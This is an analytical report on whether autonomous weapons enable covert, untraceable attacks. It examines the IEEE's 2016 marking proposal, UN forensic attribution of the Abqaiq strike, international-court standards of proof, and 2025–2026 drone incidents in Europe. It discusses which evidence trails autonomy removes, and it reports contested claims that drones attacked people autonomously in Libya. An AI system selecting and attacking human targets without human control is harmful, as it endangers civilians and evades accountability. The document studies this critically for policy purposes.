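# Covert and non-attributable use of autonomous weapons

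## What did the IEEE document say about covert use of autonomous weapons?

In December 2016, a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) wrote that autonomous weapon systems (AWS) "are by default amenable to covert and non-attributable use". An AWS is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If a weapon needs no crew or pilot, its user may be able to attack without being identified. The committee proposed that every AWS carry marks identifying whoever sent it. Governments, lawyers and engineers have debated these weapons at the United Nations and elsewhere since 2013, but much of that debate has been about the laws of war, including whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible for its mistakes.

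The IEEE is the world's largest technical professional organisation. In April 2016 the IEEE Standards Association (2016) announced a Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, open to any individual or organisation, to build consensus for standards, certifications and codes of conduct. On 13 December the initiative released version 1 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft for public discussion with more than a hundred contributors. The initiative's eight committees each listed "Issues" and answered them with "Candidate Recommendations". The recommendations were not binding, though the IEEE expected to use some of the content in its standards work. The weapons committee's twelve pages cover eleven issues, and covert use is the third.

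### The terms

Christof Heyns, then Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used nearly the same definition of an AWS in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. According to Righetti (2018), writing in the IEEE's robotics magazine, that report made autonomy in weapons an international issue. The definition was never generally accepted. Harvard PILAC, the law school's programme on international law and armed conflict, found conceptions ranging from an automated component of an existing weapon to a platform that senses, learns and launches attacks by itself. The IEEE committee treated autonomy as the delegation of decisions to a machine, function by function, so a weapon might search for targets autonomously while a person chooses among them. The committee compared this to the autonomy people give a chess program, whose user has not decided in advance what to do in every position.

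The *deployer* is the state, group or person that puts the weapon into use. It need not be the maker or seller. For example, a militia may launch a drone that was built in one country and supplied by a dealer in another. Use is *covert* when the deployer means to keep its own role hidden or deniable, even if the attack itself is public. *Attribution* means establishing who deployed the weapon, to a stated standard of proof. The standard matters because a newspaper will name a deployer on evidence that a court would reject. Use is *non-attributable* when nobody can establish who the deployer is to the standard that a response requires.

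Covert use therefore differs from non-attributable use. An attacker may be identified despite trying to hide, or may make no effort to hide and still go unidentified because the wreckage burned. *Legal attribution* is a narrower concept, meaning a finding that an act counts as the act of a particular state under international law. Investigators can know which militia launched a drone and still disagree about whether the militia was acting for a government.

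Much of the writing on AWS concerns a separate problem, the *responsibility gap*, in which everyone knows who deployed the weapon but no person can fairly be blamed for what it did. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* says that when algorithms are inscrutable and adapt unpredictably, it is very hard to prove intent or negligence by a developer, commander or deployer. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, which quotes Peter Asaro, later chair of the IEEE's weapons committee, contrasts weapons with self-driving cars. A carmaker such as Volvo can accept strict liability and pay for accidental harm whether or not it was at fault, but liability for weapons is much more ambiguous.

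Either problem can occur without the other. If a government openly sends an AWS against what turns out to be the wrong convoy, everyone knows who deployed it, but there may be nobody to convict. A man who programs a drone to kill a rival and then hides his involvement is plainly guilty, but he may never be found. A mark naming the deployer would help in the second case but do very little in the first.

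### The claim, the reasoning and the remedy

In a short entry on covert use, the IEEE committee reasoned that a given AWS lacks a clear owner, which gives states and non-state groups an incentive to use force covertly or non-attributably, and to do so at scale. It expected this to lead easily to "unaccountable violence and societal havoc". Because people delegate to these weapons the authority to use force, the committee recommended that each one must be designed to be attributable to the entity that deployed it, through external and internal physical markings and through its software.

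The committee asserted without argument that autonomous weapons would lack an identifiable owner. It cited no AWS attack whose perpetrator had stayed unknown, and it did not explain why a weapon that picks its own targets should be harder to trace than a remotely controlled drone or a landmine. The claim that anonymity would create an incentive to attack rests on familiar reasoning, since an attacker who expects no reprisal risks less by attacking.

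The phrase "by default" partly clarifies the claim. The committee used it again some pages later, about automation and the rapid escalation of conflicts, and in both places it seems to mean how a thing behaves unless someone designs it otherwise. On that reading, the claim is only that an AWS bears no sign of its deployer unless someone adds one. The same is true of a rifle, so the claim still needs an explanation of what autonomy adds.

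Other parts of the chapter support the idea of scale. The committee observed that autonomy means the number of weapons in an attack no longer depends on the number of people available to manage them. It also feared that the constant incursions of cyberwarfare, where offence is easier than defence, would spread to physical force. Together these points suggest many small attacks, each cheap to launch and none serious enough to justify a war, by attackers the victim cannot identify. The committee did not say this explicitly, but it is the most natural way to connect "scalable" with "covert".

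The committee was thinking chiefly of tiny, expendable aircraft, with biological weapons as the precedent, judging by the chapter's introduction and further reading. In the introduction, which is more specific than the issue itself, the committee wrote that some types of AWS are especially dangerous to society because they are "too small, insidious, or obfuscated" for anyone to attribute them to the deploying entity. The further reading includes an encyclopedia article by Elizabeth Bahr on attributing the use of biological weapons, which may leave little evidence beyond sick people and a sample. The other two items are about the Close-In Covert Autonomous Disposable Aircraft (CICADA) and Adam Piore's 2014 magazine article "Rise of the Insect Drones".

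The document's claim about covert use is easier to defend in the introduction, where it covers "some types of AWS", than on page 72, where it covers AWS in general. On the same page, the committee listed Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome, defensive systems that automatically intercept incoming missiles or shells once someone has switched them on. It is clear who owns an Iron Dome battery. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) object to treating AWS as a class at all, because designers can add autonomous functions to virtually any weapon. They were not writing about covert use, but their objection weakens the general claim. Whether a weapon hides its deployer seems to depend on its size, its range and how it reached the target at least as much as on who or what chose the target.

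In its recommendation, the committee wrote that AWS "are required to be attributable", but it cited no law that requires this, and the sentence is best read as a proposal. The committee did not describe what the marks would look like or how anyone would read them after an explosion. It named no body to issue them, keep a register or punish a deployer who filed them off. A factory can stamp a serial number once to identify the maker, but the deployer may change whenever the weapon changes hands. Somebody would have to renew the deployer's mark at each transfer, and a group planning a covert attack would have a strong reason not to.

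The rest of the chapter further complicates the recommendation. The committee held that AWS without meaningful human control should be prohibited and that designing AWS to target people is unethical, but it left room for semi-autonomous weapons and for defensive systems aimed at objects. An engineer who followed the whole chapter would therefore never build the insect-sized lethal weapons that prompted the call for marks, and would mostly be marking equipment whose ownership is rarely in doubt. The recommendation makes more sense as a fallback in case some states and companies build the weapons the committee opposed anyway.

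### Logs and customers

An entry on accountability directly follows the one on covert use, and the two are easy to confuse. The accountability entry covers weapons whose design or use nobody can inspect, and what one may reasonably expect of commanders and operators. The committee asked for logs that authenticate each user, audit trails, and controls clear enough that the user "could be held culpable". It also wanted tamper-proof storage for authorisation signals, an idea it took from a 2013 paper by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann.

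Those measures deal mainly with the responsibility gap. A log records which officer authorised an attack and what that officer knew, and it is most useful to someone who already has access to the deployer's records. The victim of an anonymous attack lacks that access but may have wreckage, so the covert-use recommendation calls for identifying information on and in the weapon. However, a log stored on board could also identify the deployer if it were recovered intact.

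Later in the chapter, the committee expected AWS to spread to militias, rebel groups, private military contractors and individuals. It gave the example of a warlord who targets a rival tribe by its members' Facebook interests, DNA, phones or looks. To address this, it said suppliers have "an obligation to know one's customer" and must design weapons to resist tampering for unintended use. It also suggested further work on technical barriers to proliferation, such as "cryptographic chain authorization", but did not explain how this would work. A seller who keeps good records can at least tell investigators where a weapon first went. The committee did not connect the duty to know one's customer with its marking proposal, although a mark is of little use without a record of what it refers to.

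### What became of the recommendation

The initiative rewrote the weapons chapter for version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which it released in December 2017 and again opened to comment. In the executive summary, the IEEE said it hoped the issues and recommendations would help national and global policies emerge. It published the replies unedited in *EADv2 Feedback*. Some are relevant to the weakness of the marking proposal, although they concern autonomous systems in general. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, wrote that trusting self-regulation "has never been wise" and asked for unbiased checks by third parties. Emil Vlad, another engineer, wanted makers to build ethically neutral systems and transfer as much responsibility as possible to the user, as with a knife. Applied to weapons, Vlad's approach would make identifying the user even more important.

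The 2019 first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which followed the two drafts, has eleven chapters, none of them on weapons. According to its acknowledgements, the chapters of three committees, including Asaro's, were missing "for timing reasons" and might appear later, once they had completed review and the IEEE had accepted them. The IEEE had therefore postponed the weapons chapter rather than rejected the covert-use claim, but the edition that engineers were meant to use lacked the marking recommendation. Its general principles tell creators to guard against misuse and to provide a clear rationale for every decision a system makes, but neither measure gives an investigator the name of whoever deployed a weapon.

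Two years later, the chapter had still not appeared, and Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021), in *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems*, described the IEEE's work specifically on weapons ethics as still under development. A separate group under the Standards Association had published a paper in May 2021 on the ethical and technical challenges of AWS. Miracchi and colleagues summarise that paper as ten roughly sequential steps, in which clear technical definitions make it possible to state specific legal obligations, and these in turn support guidelines for design, testing, operation and verification. They mention neither covert use nor marks in their summary.

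A successor group produced IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper on autonomous systems in military use. Its stated purpose is to help determine human responsibility and accountability at every stage of a system's life, and Conn and colleagues describe it as a way to find the points where people make the major decisions. The group said it was building on *Ethically Aligned Design*, which it dated to 2019, but its link leads to version 2, the draft that still had a weapons chapter.

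In this framework the emphasis has moved to the responsibility gap, the question of which human, among the many who design, buy, test and use a system, made the decision that mattered. Conn and colleagues build on the framework to propose that developers keep a database for each defence system, recording who is responsible for each autonomous function. They compare this to an air accident inquiry that works back through an aircraft's history. But such an inquiry normally starts with a known airline, and they expect most of the databases to stay confidential or secret, so a country that recovered an unidentified drone from its own territory could not look it up. The IEEE lists no active standards project or approved standard from the group that wrote the 2024 framework to turn it into binding technical requirements.

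## How is an attack traced to its deployer, and what does autonomy change?

Investigators already trace weapons whose users hide or lie, and most of their methods do not require a pilot. But when the IEEE committee proposed marking autonomous weapons, it assumed that investigators would otherwise struggle to learn who had sent them. Investigators try to establish who made the weapon, where it set off, who launched it and who gave the order. They often learn who made it, but much less often who gave the order.

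### From wreckage to a name

The panels of experts that monitor arms embargoes for the UN Security Council produce some of the most detailed public investigations. *Rapport final du Groupe d’experts sur le Yémen* (Gunaratne, Himmiche and colleagues, 2020) describes the methods and findings of the five-member panel for Yemen. Much of the panel's work concerned the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen and has fired drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia.

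An investigation usually starts with debris. The Panel tries to inspect a weapon as soon as possible after its capture, to prevent doubts about who has handled it since. Investigators use the weapon's shape, materials and workmanship to narrow down who made it. For example, the Panel examined a delta-wing drone with a carbon-fibre body and judged it much better made than the drones the Houthis assemble themselves.

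The Panel also traces parts by their serial and batch numbers, asking the manufacturer who bought a part and then asking the buyer where it went. In one case it matched the serial numbers on rocket-launcher sights captured in Aden to kits that Belarus had exported to a Tehran company in 2016. The paperwork listed Iran's defence ministry as the end user. Iran replied that its own units were still using the sights with those numbers. The records showed who had bought the sights, but not how they had reached Aden.

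Ordinary commercial parts are harder to trace. One carburettor in the delta-wing drones matched a batch of 500 that an Irish company made in 2011 and that went in small lots to resellers across Europe and the United States. The Panel also depends on replies to its letters. It sent more than 140 in 2019 and was still waiting for more than 50 replies the following January. In April 2020 the UN withdrew the Panel's report and reissued it as the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020), with changes to the table of components and other parts, because one letter had not reached the government concerned in time.

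Investigators reconstruct the flight path from the angle of the damage, camera footage, radar and how far the weapon could fly on its fuel. This gives them a direction and a maximum range, and the area within those limits may include several countries. A remotely piloted drone can also provide radio evidence, because it exchanges signals with its operator and receivers in different places can locate a transmitter. If the flight computer survives, its memory may hold the route, but whoever recovers the wreck decides who can read it. Despite many requests to Saudi Arabia, the Panel could not inspect flight recorders and guidance systems that were important to its inquiries.

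To identify the people responsible, investigators usually need witnesses, a captured launch crew or secret intelligence such as intercepted orders. Governments rarely publish enough of this intelligence for outsiders to check it. A claim of responsibility is weak evidence on its own, because a group may want credit for an attack it did not carry out. Governments may also deny their own attacks.

In its inquiries into explosive weapons and the laws of war, the Panel treats such statements as one source among several. It looks for at least three kinds of source, such as eyewitnesses, images of fragments and another organisation's investigation, and it normally lets the accused reply. Its standard of proof is less clear, because in the same paragraph it asks for both "reasonable grounds to believe" and proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", which are very different standards in a criminal court.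 Sometimes the Panel could not name an attacker. In United Nations (2021), it wrote that it remained unclear who had attacked civilian ships around Yemen in 2020.

### The attack on Abqaiq and Khurais

Before dawn on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi Aramco sites, the oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and the Khurais oil field. The attack cut the company's output from 9.8 million barrels a day to about 4.1 million. The Houthis quickly claimed the attack and said they had used ten drones. The United States, European powers and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement (Daily Sabah, 2020).

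The Panel visited both sites and examined the weapons in Riyadh. It put the number of weapons at 25 or more: at least 18 drones at Abqaiq, at least four cruise missiles at Khurais, and three more missiles that, according to Saudi officials, had crashed in the desert. This did not fit the claim of ten drones. Four days after the attack, a Houthi spokesman described a new type of drone that could drop four guided bombs and promised pictures, but the Panel had seen none when it wrote its report. The damage also pointed to an approach from the north or north-west at Abqaiq and from the north or north-east at Khurais, although Yemen lies to the south.

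The Panel then estimated how far the weapons could fly. The drone had a 25-litre tank and an engine that burned about 8.2 litres an hour, so it could stay up for about three hours. At its likely speed of 180 to 210 kilometres an hour, it would cover 540 to 630 kilometres. A second tank of ten litres, which one government reported but the Panel never saw, would raise the range to between 760 and 900 kilometres. The same method gave about 800 kilometres for the missile. Houthi territory is roughly 1,200 kilometres from Abqaiq and 1,000 from Khurais.

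The Panel called its range estimate very rough, and it depends heavily on the size of the tank. One government told the Panel that the drone carried 60 litres. At the same speed and consumption, that would give it a range of more than 1,300 kilometres, enough to reach Abqaiq from Yemen in a straight line. The Panel rejected the figure because it did not believe the fuselage could hold that much fuel. It also doubted that the Houthis had launched the attack from Yemen because a detour to arrive from the north would have used more fuel, and the scale and precision of the attack went beyond anything it had seen from them. A government that had read one drone's flight computer reported a waypoint about 200 kilometres north-west of Abqaiq, though the Panel could not verify this.

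In its detailed case study, the Panel concluded that the Houthis did not launch the attacks. In its summary, it more cautiously called them "unlikely to be responsible" (as quoted in USIP's *U.N. Report*). The Panel thought it possible in theory, but highly unlikely, that the Houthis had fired from inside Saudi Arabia, from another country, or from a ship or aircraft. It did not say who had launched the attacks.

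The evidence about the maker grew stronger over the following months. In the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020), the Secretary-General reported that the drones and missiles, or parts of them, were of Iranian origin. The manufacturer of two fuel pressure sensors found in the missiles had told UN staff that it shipped them to its distributor in Iran in March 2018. Some of the drone engines resembled one that Iran had exhibited in 2014. Iran replied that the sensor was not the kind of item a government monitors. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reported that Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said the United States had coerced the UN into relying on forged documents.

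But even conclusive proof that Iran made the weapons would not have shown who fired them, because the Houthis were using weapons of the same design. The Panel found that other attacks with the same types of drone and missile seemed to have come from Yemen. In November 2019 a US warship stopped a boat that was reportedly heading for the Yemeni coast with parts of the same kind of missile on board. Investigators may not even learn when a weapon changed hands. Crisis Group quotes a senior UN official as saying that debris from later missile attacks was Iranian in origin, but that the UN could not determine when Iran might have transferred the ballistic missiles.

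The US government said in its *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report* (2020), published by Iran Watch, that the Panel's findings reinforced its own conclusion, shared by France, Germany and the United Kingdom, that Iran was responsible. That inference is reasonable given the weapons' origin, range and direction, but it goes further than the Panel, which did not publish a launch site or name the unit that fired.

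### What autonomy removes

Nobody has shown that the weapons at Abqaiq selected their own targets, so they cannot be counted as AWS. The case is still a useful test of attribution, because the Panel reached its conclusion without evidence from a pilot, a control signal or a captured launch crew. The engine markings, supplier records and fuel calculation would have been the same if the drones had selected the oil tanks themselves.

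Autonomy makes more difference to drones that a person steers by radio from nearby. The radio signal can reveal where the operator is, the operator has to stay within range, and the controller may keep a record of the flight. An autonomous drone needs no operator, radio link or controller once it is in the air. If it can also wait before attacking, the people who launched it may have left long before anyone starts looking. This is a serious loss to investigators, because finding the operator is often the quickest way to find the deployer.

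Somebody still has to buy the parts, assemble and test the weapon, and take it to the launch site. Autonomy may even leave more evidence, because a machine that chooses its own targets has to store in software what a pilot would otherwise remember, such as what the target looks like and where it may attack. If that software survives the explosion, it may show what the deployer intended. It is less likely to show who the deployer was, because people can copy or buy software just as they can an engine.

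Most of the other obstacles to tracing have little to do with autonomy and apply equally to a hobby drone with a person at the controls. An explosion can destroy labels and memory. Commercial parts pass through many hands. The Panel observed that an attacker needs only a modest workshop and imported components, most of which are not classed as weapons. Low cost increases the number of possible suspects, and small drones are harder to spot on radar. A large autonomous missile that only two countries could build would be easier to trace than a hobby drone.

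The IEEE's phrase "by default" is therefore accurate only in the limited sense that an AWS, like most weapons, doesn't carry its deployer's mark. Autonomy is rarely the main reason an attack can't be traced. The IEEE's claim is stronger for small, cheap weapons, whose parts are already the hardest to trace. Autonomy removes the operator, who might otherwise be traced, and lets these weapons fly beyond radio range and in greater numbers than people could steer.

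### The "perfect (war) crime"

Two years before the IEEE document, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) made a bolder version of the argument in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*. They pointed out that a manufacturer is responsible for a defective product and a soldier for a war crime, but an autonomous weapon that breaks the laws of war is in some ways both product and soldier. If nobody can identify its maker or owner, there is nobody to charge. If it crosses a border, the other side cannot tell whether it strayed or was meant as an attack. They concluded that an intelligent, ruthless and untraceable proxy would be an ideal tool for the perfect crime. Their precedents included child soldiers, the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the Lillehammer affair of 1973, in which Israeli agents killed the wrong man in Norway, and the unidentified troops in Crimea in 2014.

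The argument assumes that the weapon is untraceable, which is the point in dispute. Its example of an unattributable drone is the RQ-170 that Iran captured in 2011, but the United States admitted that the drone was American and asked for it back. The Bay of Pigs and Lillehammer operations did not stay secret either. Cuba captured more than a thousand of the invaders, and Norwegian police arrested several of the Israeli agents. These failures partly support the argument, because a drone, unlike a prisoner, cannot be questioned. But an attack would be untraceable only if every other trail failed too, and autonomy does not ensure that.

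Englert and colleagues also worried about what a government might say if investigators traced the weapon to it. Their paper is mainly about the theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem). They use it to construct a situation in which one choice is clearly right and all the information is available, yet no computer program can make the right choice in every such case. A government could cite this result to excuse an atrocity as an unavoidable malfunction. They rightly say this would misconstrue the theorem, which implies that any program will fail in some cases, but not that a particular attack was one of them.

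The excuse would also fail as a defence against legal attribution. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) cites the rule that the acts of a state's organs count as acts of the state. If a state's armed forces field an autonomous system, an act is attributable to the state whether a person or the machine carried it out. Autonomy does make it harder to hold an individual responsible (the responsibility gap).

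### What a court requires

Governments can accuse each other on evidence they keep secret, but a state that responds with force may later have to prove its case. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) considered US attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. The United States called the attacks self-defence, citing a missile that hit the ship *Sea Isle City* in October 1987 and a mine that damaged the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* in April 1988. Iran suggested that Iraq might have been behind both. The Court said it did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to be responsible, because the United States had to prove that it was Iran, and its claim failed if it could not.

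The evidence on the missile was thin because the United States had recovered no fragments, the satellite images were unclear, and the main witness gave his account ten years later. The evidence on the mine was better. Searchers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, including those aboard an Iranian vessel that US forces had boarded. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Both sides had been laying mines at the time, and the matching numbers came from neighbouring mines, since the one that struck the ship had exploded. An identifying number on a weapon may therefore not be enough to satisfy a court.

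The Court also considered whether the attacks were aimed at the United States. It noted that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular ship, only programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. By the US account, the missile flew straight and then locked on to a target up to 12 degrees either side of its course, so in effect the missile selected the ship. The Court counted this against treating the incident as an armed attack on the United States. An AWS that chooses among many possible targets could raise the same problem even when its deployer is known, so autonomy may matter more here for proving intent than for tracing the weapon.

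A victim may have a claim even if nobody identifies the attacker. In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about the mines in its waters that killed 45 British officers and sailors. The United Kingdom alleged that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but the Court found the evidence too uncertain for so grave a charge. It did accept that Albania must have known about the minelaying, because Albania had been guarding the strait closely, the minelayers must have spent at least two hours there, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. A victim may rely more freely on such circumstantial evidence because a state has exclusive control of its own territory.

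By the same reasoning, a government that knew of a drone attack from its territory and gave no warning could be responsible whoever launched it. The victim would still have to show where the drones came from and that the government knew, which would be harder for a few small drones than for a minefield laid in view of coastguards. The victim also may not collect evidence on that territory without the government's consent. The British navy had swept the strait against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them, and the Court ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty.

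To attribute an armed group's attack to a foreign sponsor, the victim must also show that the sponsor controlled it. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, on US support for rebels in that country, the Court required "effective control" of the specific operation. Nayak and colleagues summarise the judgment as holding that financing, organising and equipping the group, selecting its targets and planning the operation as a whole were not enough. If the Houthis had attacked Abqaiq with Iranian weapons, supplying those weapons would not in itself have made it Iran's attack. A state that wants to avoid legal attribution may therefore gain more from using a proxy than from using an autonomous weapon. A supplier that also wrote the targeting software would arguably have selected the targets, but even that might not be enough under this test.

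Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution establishes which state's system acted, operational attribution establishes who deployed it, and command attribution establishes who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. They wrote the framework for cyber operations, and their examples include Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, and NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack of 2017. They rate the technical evidence that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet as strong, but no public record shows which unit or commander deployed it. US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, but the chain of authorisation remains undocumented.

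The framework needs some adjustment for physical weapons. Malik and colleagues treat technical attribution as established when forensic evidence shows that a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation. In their cyber examples, much of that evidence consists of code and infrastructure that the same group had used before. A drone or missile can be sold or given away, so identifying its maker does much less to establish who controlled it. Investigators therefore need to identify the maker first, as a separate finding from who had control.

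## Have recent drone attacks gone unattributed, and did the attackers benefit?

During 2026 several European governments tried, with mixed success, to establish who had sent drones against or near ships, an airport, a power plant and an air base. Nobody has shown that any of these drones chose its own target, so the incidents are evidence about uncrewed weapons in general and only indirectly about AWS. The table lists these incidents alongside three earlier cases in which there was little doubt about who the deployer was.

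| Incident | Evidence available | Accused party | Claimed? | Autonomy shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ships off Bulgaria, 6 and 13 October 2026 | No debris by 15 October | Russia: likely, but Bulgaria could not prove it | No | No |
| *Contship Jet*, off Bulgaria, 28 October 2026 | Photograph of a sea drone, features of its electronics | Russia: certain, according to a NATO official | No | No |
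| Auvere power plant, Estonia, 25 March 2026 | Badly damaged fragments | Nobody | No | No |
| Leipzig/Halle Airport, Germany, August 2026 | Unexploded drone, two other drones, a scrap of glove | Russia: the German government's firm finding | No, Russia denied it | No |
| RAF Lakenheath, Britain, November 2026 | No drones | Iran: suspected, according to unnamed sources | No | No |
| Russian air bases, June 2025 | Wreckage and launch trucks | Ukraine: undisputed | Yes, the same day | Only in navigation |
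| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran, November 2020 | Damaged robotic gun | Israel: widely accepted | No | No, a person fired remotely |
| Retreating convoys, Libya, 2020 | Model of weapon | Government forces with Turkish supplies | Open warfare | Disputed |

### The Black Sea sinkings

On 6 October, drones sank one merchant ship and set another on fire about 70 nautical miles off the Bulgarian coast, according to Xinhua's *Bulgaria PM summons Russian ambassador after merchant ship attacks* (2026). A week later drones hit two more. The *HS Dignity* sank, leaving 11 of its crew missing, and Bulgarian rescuers took all 15 people off the damaged *Chelsea 3*.

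Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, suspected Russia and summoned its ambassador, but he told parliament that "we cannot prove it," according to Naharnet's *Bulgaria says Russia was likely behind Black Sea drone strikes* (2026). He reasoned that Ukraine had no motive to attack the *Chelsea 3*, which had Ukrainian owners, and that the results favoured Russia. The ambassador replied that a third party might have staged the attacks as a provocation. Radev's argument made Russia the most likely suspect but could not rule this out, because anyone who wanted to frame Russia would also have picked a Ukrainian ship. The type of weapon did not identify the attacker either, because both Russia and Ukraine use sea drones. As of 15 October, a newsletter's running record, America 2.0's *Black Sea Sinkings* (2026), listed no recovered debris and no published government evidence.

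The evidence improved as the attacks continued. Another cargo ship sank off the Romanian port of Constanța on 23 October, and Romania's president blamed Russia the same day, according to AFP's *Romania Blames Russia for Deadly Drone Attack on Cargo Ship* (2026). Five days later, three sea drones sank the container ship *Contship Jet* off Bulgaria. A French patrol aircraft had spotted the drones about half an hour earlier, which gave the crew time to leave, and France published a photograph of one. Cook's *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO’s doorstep, official says* (2026) reported on 4 November that NATO intelligence had identified the drones as Russian. A NATO official said design features of the electronics marked them as Russian-made, and that a second intelligence source was certain.

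This is much better evidence than motive, though outsiders cannot check it because the official was anonymous and did not explain how analysts had examined the electronics. The electronics show only who made the drones. The claim that Russia also launched them rests on the second source and the circumstances, but it is still by far the most plausible explanation. The finding concerned only the *Contship Jet*, and applying it to the four ships hit earlier in the month means assuming that the same attacker hit them all. Radev still declined to confirm that Russia was responsible.

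### Why Germany named a culprit and Estonia did not

On 4 August a drone carrying explosives was found near Ukrainian cargo planes at Leipzig/Halle Airport, its detonator having failed. A second drone had collided with another cargo plane, and a third appeared near the airport ten days later. On 1 September the German government said it held Russia responsible, according to i24NEWS's *Russia behind failed Leipzig airport drone attack, Germany says following investigation* (2026). The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the attack fitted Russia's established pattern of hybrid warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open war, and that such professional planning could only indicate Russian involvement. Professional planning alone is weak evidence of Russian involvement, because other states also employ professionals.

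More specific evidence became public eleven days later. Zoria (2026), in *A Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal*, reported that investigators had identified two suspects, one who had handled preparation and logistics and another who had left a scrap of glove on the equipment that flew the drone. The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026) identified them as a Russian, Oleg L., and a Belarusian, Andrei K. Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) was more cautious about the link to Russian intelligence, reporting that clues "apparently point" to it. If the link holds, Germany has traced the attack through the people who prepared it to the state behind them, which investigators rarely manage.

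A drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant at 3:43 in the morning on 25 March and exploded. Prosecutors closed their inquiry in October because the surviving parts were too badly damaged to show where the drone came from, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). They had considered whether it was a stray Ukrainian drone and had consulted Ukrainian experts, but did not reach an answer. They can reopen the case if new evidence appears. Neither the prosecutors nor the Estonian security service found any sign that anyone had meant to attack Estonia. The drone's origin remains unknown, but the incident is a poor example of covert use, which requires a deployer who is trying to hide.

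The drones at RAF Lakenheath, the largest US Air Force base in Britain, left even less evidence. *US Air Force Responds to Drone Activity at RAF Lakenheath Base* (Parry, 2026) reports that the Air Force named no suspect after an incident on 13 November and said no people, aircraft or infrastructure had been affected. Two weeks later, *US military repelled drones at UK airbase this month, FT reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Financial Times account that US forces had driven off half a dozen drones and recovered none. The newspaper's sources suspected a link to Iran. The suspicion has a basis, since reports of Iranian threats had already led the United States to move aircraft from a neighbouring base, but it may also have come from the timing alone. Nobody has reported that the drones were armed.

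Much of the difference comes from how much physical evidence investigators had. Germany had three drones and some of the equipment used to fly them. Estonia had fragments, and at Lakenheath the defenders protected the base by driving the drones away, which also removed the evidence. Investigators were lucky that the bomb at Leipzig did not go off, although the other two drones and the glove would have survived an explosion.

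Attribution in the *Contship Jet* case depended more on surveillance. A patrol aircraft was overhead when the drones came, and repeated attacks had already drawn attention to the area. Having few suspects also helped, because Russia and Ukraine are the two countries fighting over Black Sea trade, and evidence against one is nearly enough to identify the attacker. A small drone over eastern England, by contrast, could belong to a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or a reckless hobbyist.

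### Three cases with a known deployer

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into the country in trucks. The drones took off near their targets, so their flight paths would not have led investigators back to Ukraine, but President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly praised the operation that evening. According to the SBU, drones that lost their radio signal continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence. This account describes autonomous navigation towards targets that people had already picked, and does not establish that software chose which aircraft to hit.

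Israel has never officially claimed the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons programme, near Tehran in November 2020. According to a *New York Times* investigation by Bergman and Fassihi in September 2021, a marksman outside Iran used a satellite link to fire a machine gun mounted on a robotic device in a parked pickup truck. Software corrected for the 1.6-second signal delay and for the movement of the truck and Fakhrizadeh's car. Explosives in the truck were meant to destroy the device but left most of it intact. The weapon was remotely controlled, despite early reports of a killer robot. Although its operator was beyond the reach of Iranian police, Iran blamed Israel almost at once because Israel had the motive and a record of similar killings.

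In Libya, it was clear who had deployed the drones but not whether they had attacked autonomously. In 2020, forces of the internationally recognised government pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that "lethal autonomous weapons systems" were used in the pursuit, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and that such weapons needed no data link to an operator. The Panel gave no evidence that a Kargu-2 had been in an autonomous mode during an attack, and it did not say that one had killed anyone in that mode, though many newspapers took the report to describe the first time a machine had hunted people by itself. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to approve each attack.

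Investigators may not be able to resolve such a dispute from wreckage alone, since the same drone can attack with or without a person choosing the target. This makes the IEEE claim hard to test directly. If investigators cannot tell which attacks were autonomous, nobody can compare how often autonomous and remotely controlled attacks go unsolved.

### How common are unattributed attacks?

There appears to be no reliable figure for the share of drone attacks whose perpetrators are unknown. *Targeted Small Drone Attacks on Civilians*, an online map and database, collects examples since 2018 from public sources. Its compilers warn that it is incomplete and not fully validated. They also chose which attacks to include, so the share with unknown perpetrators in the database may differ from the share among all attacks.

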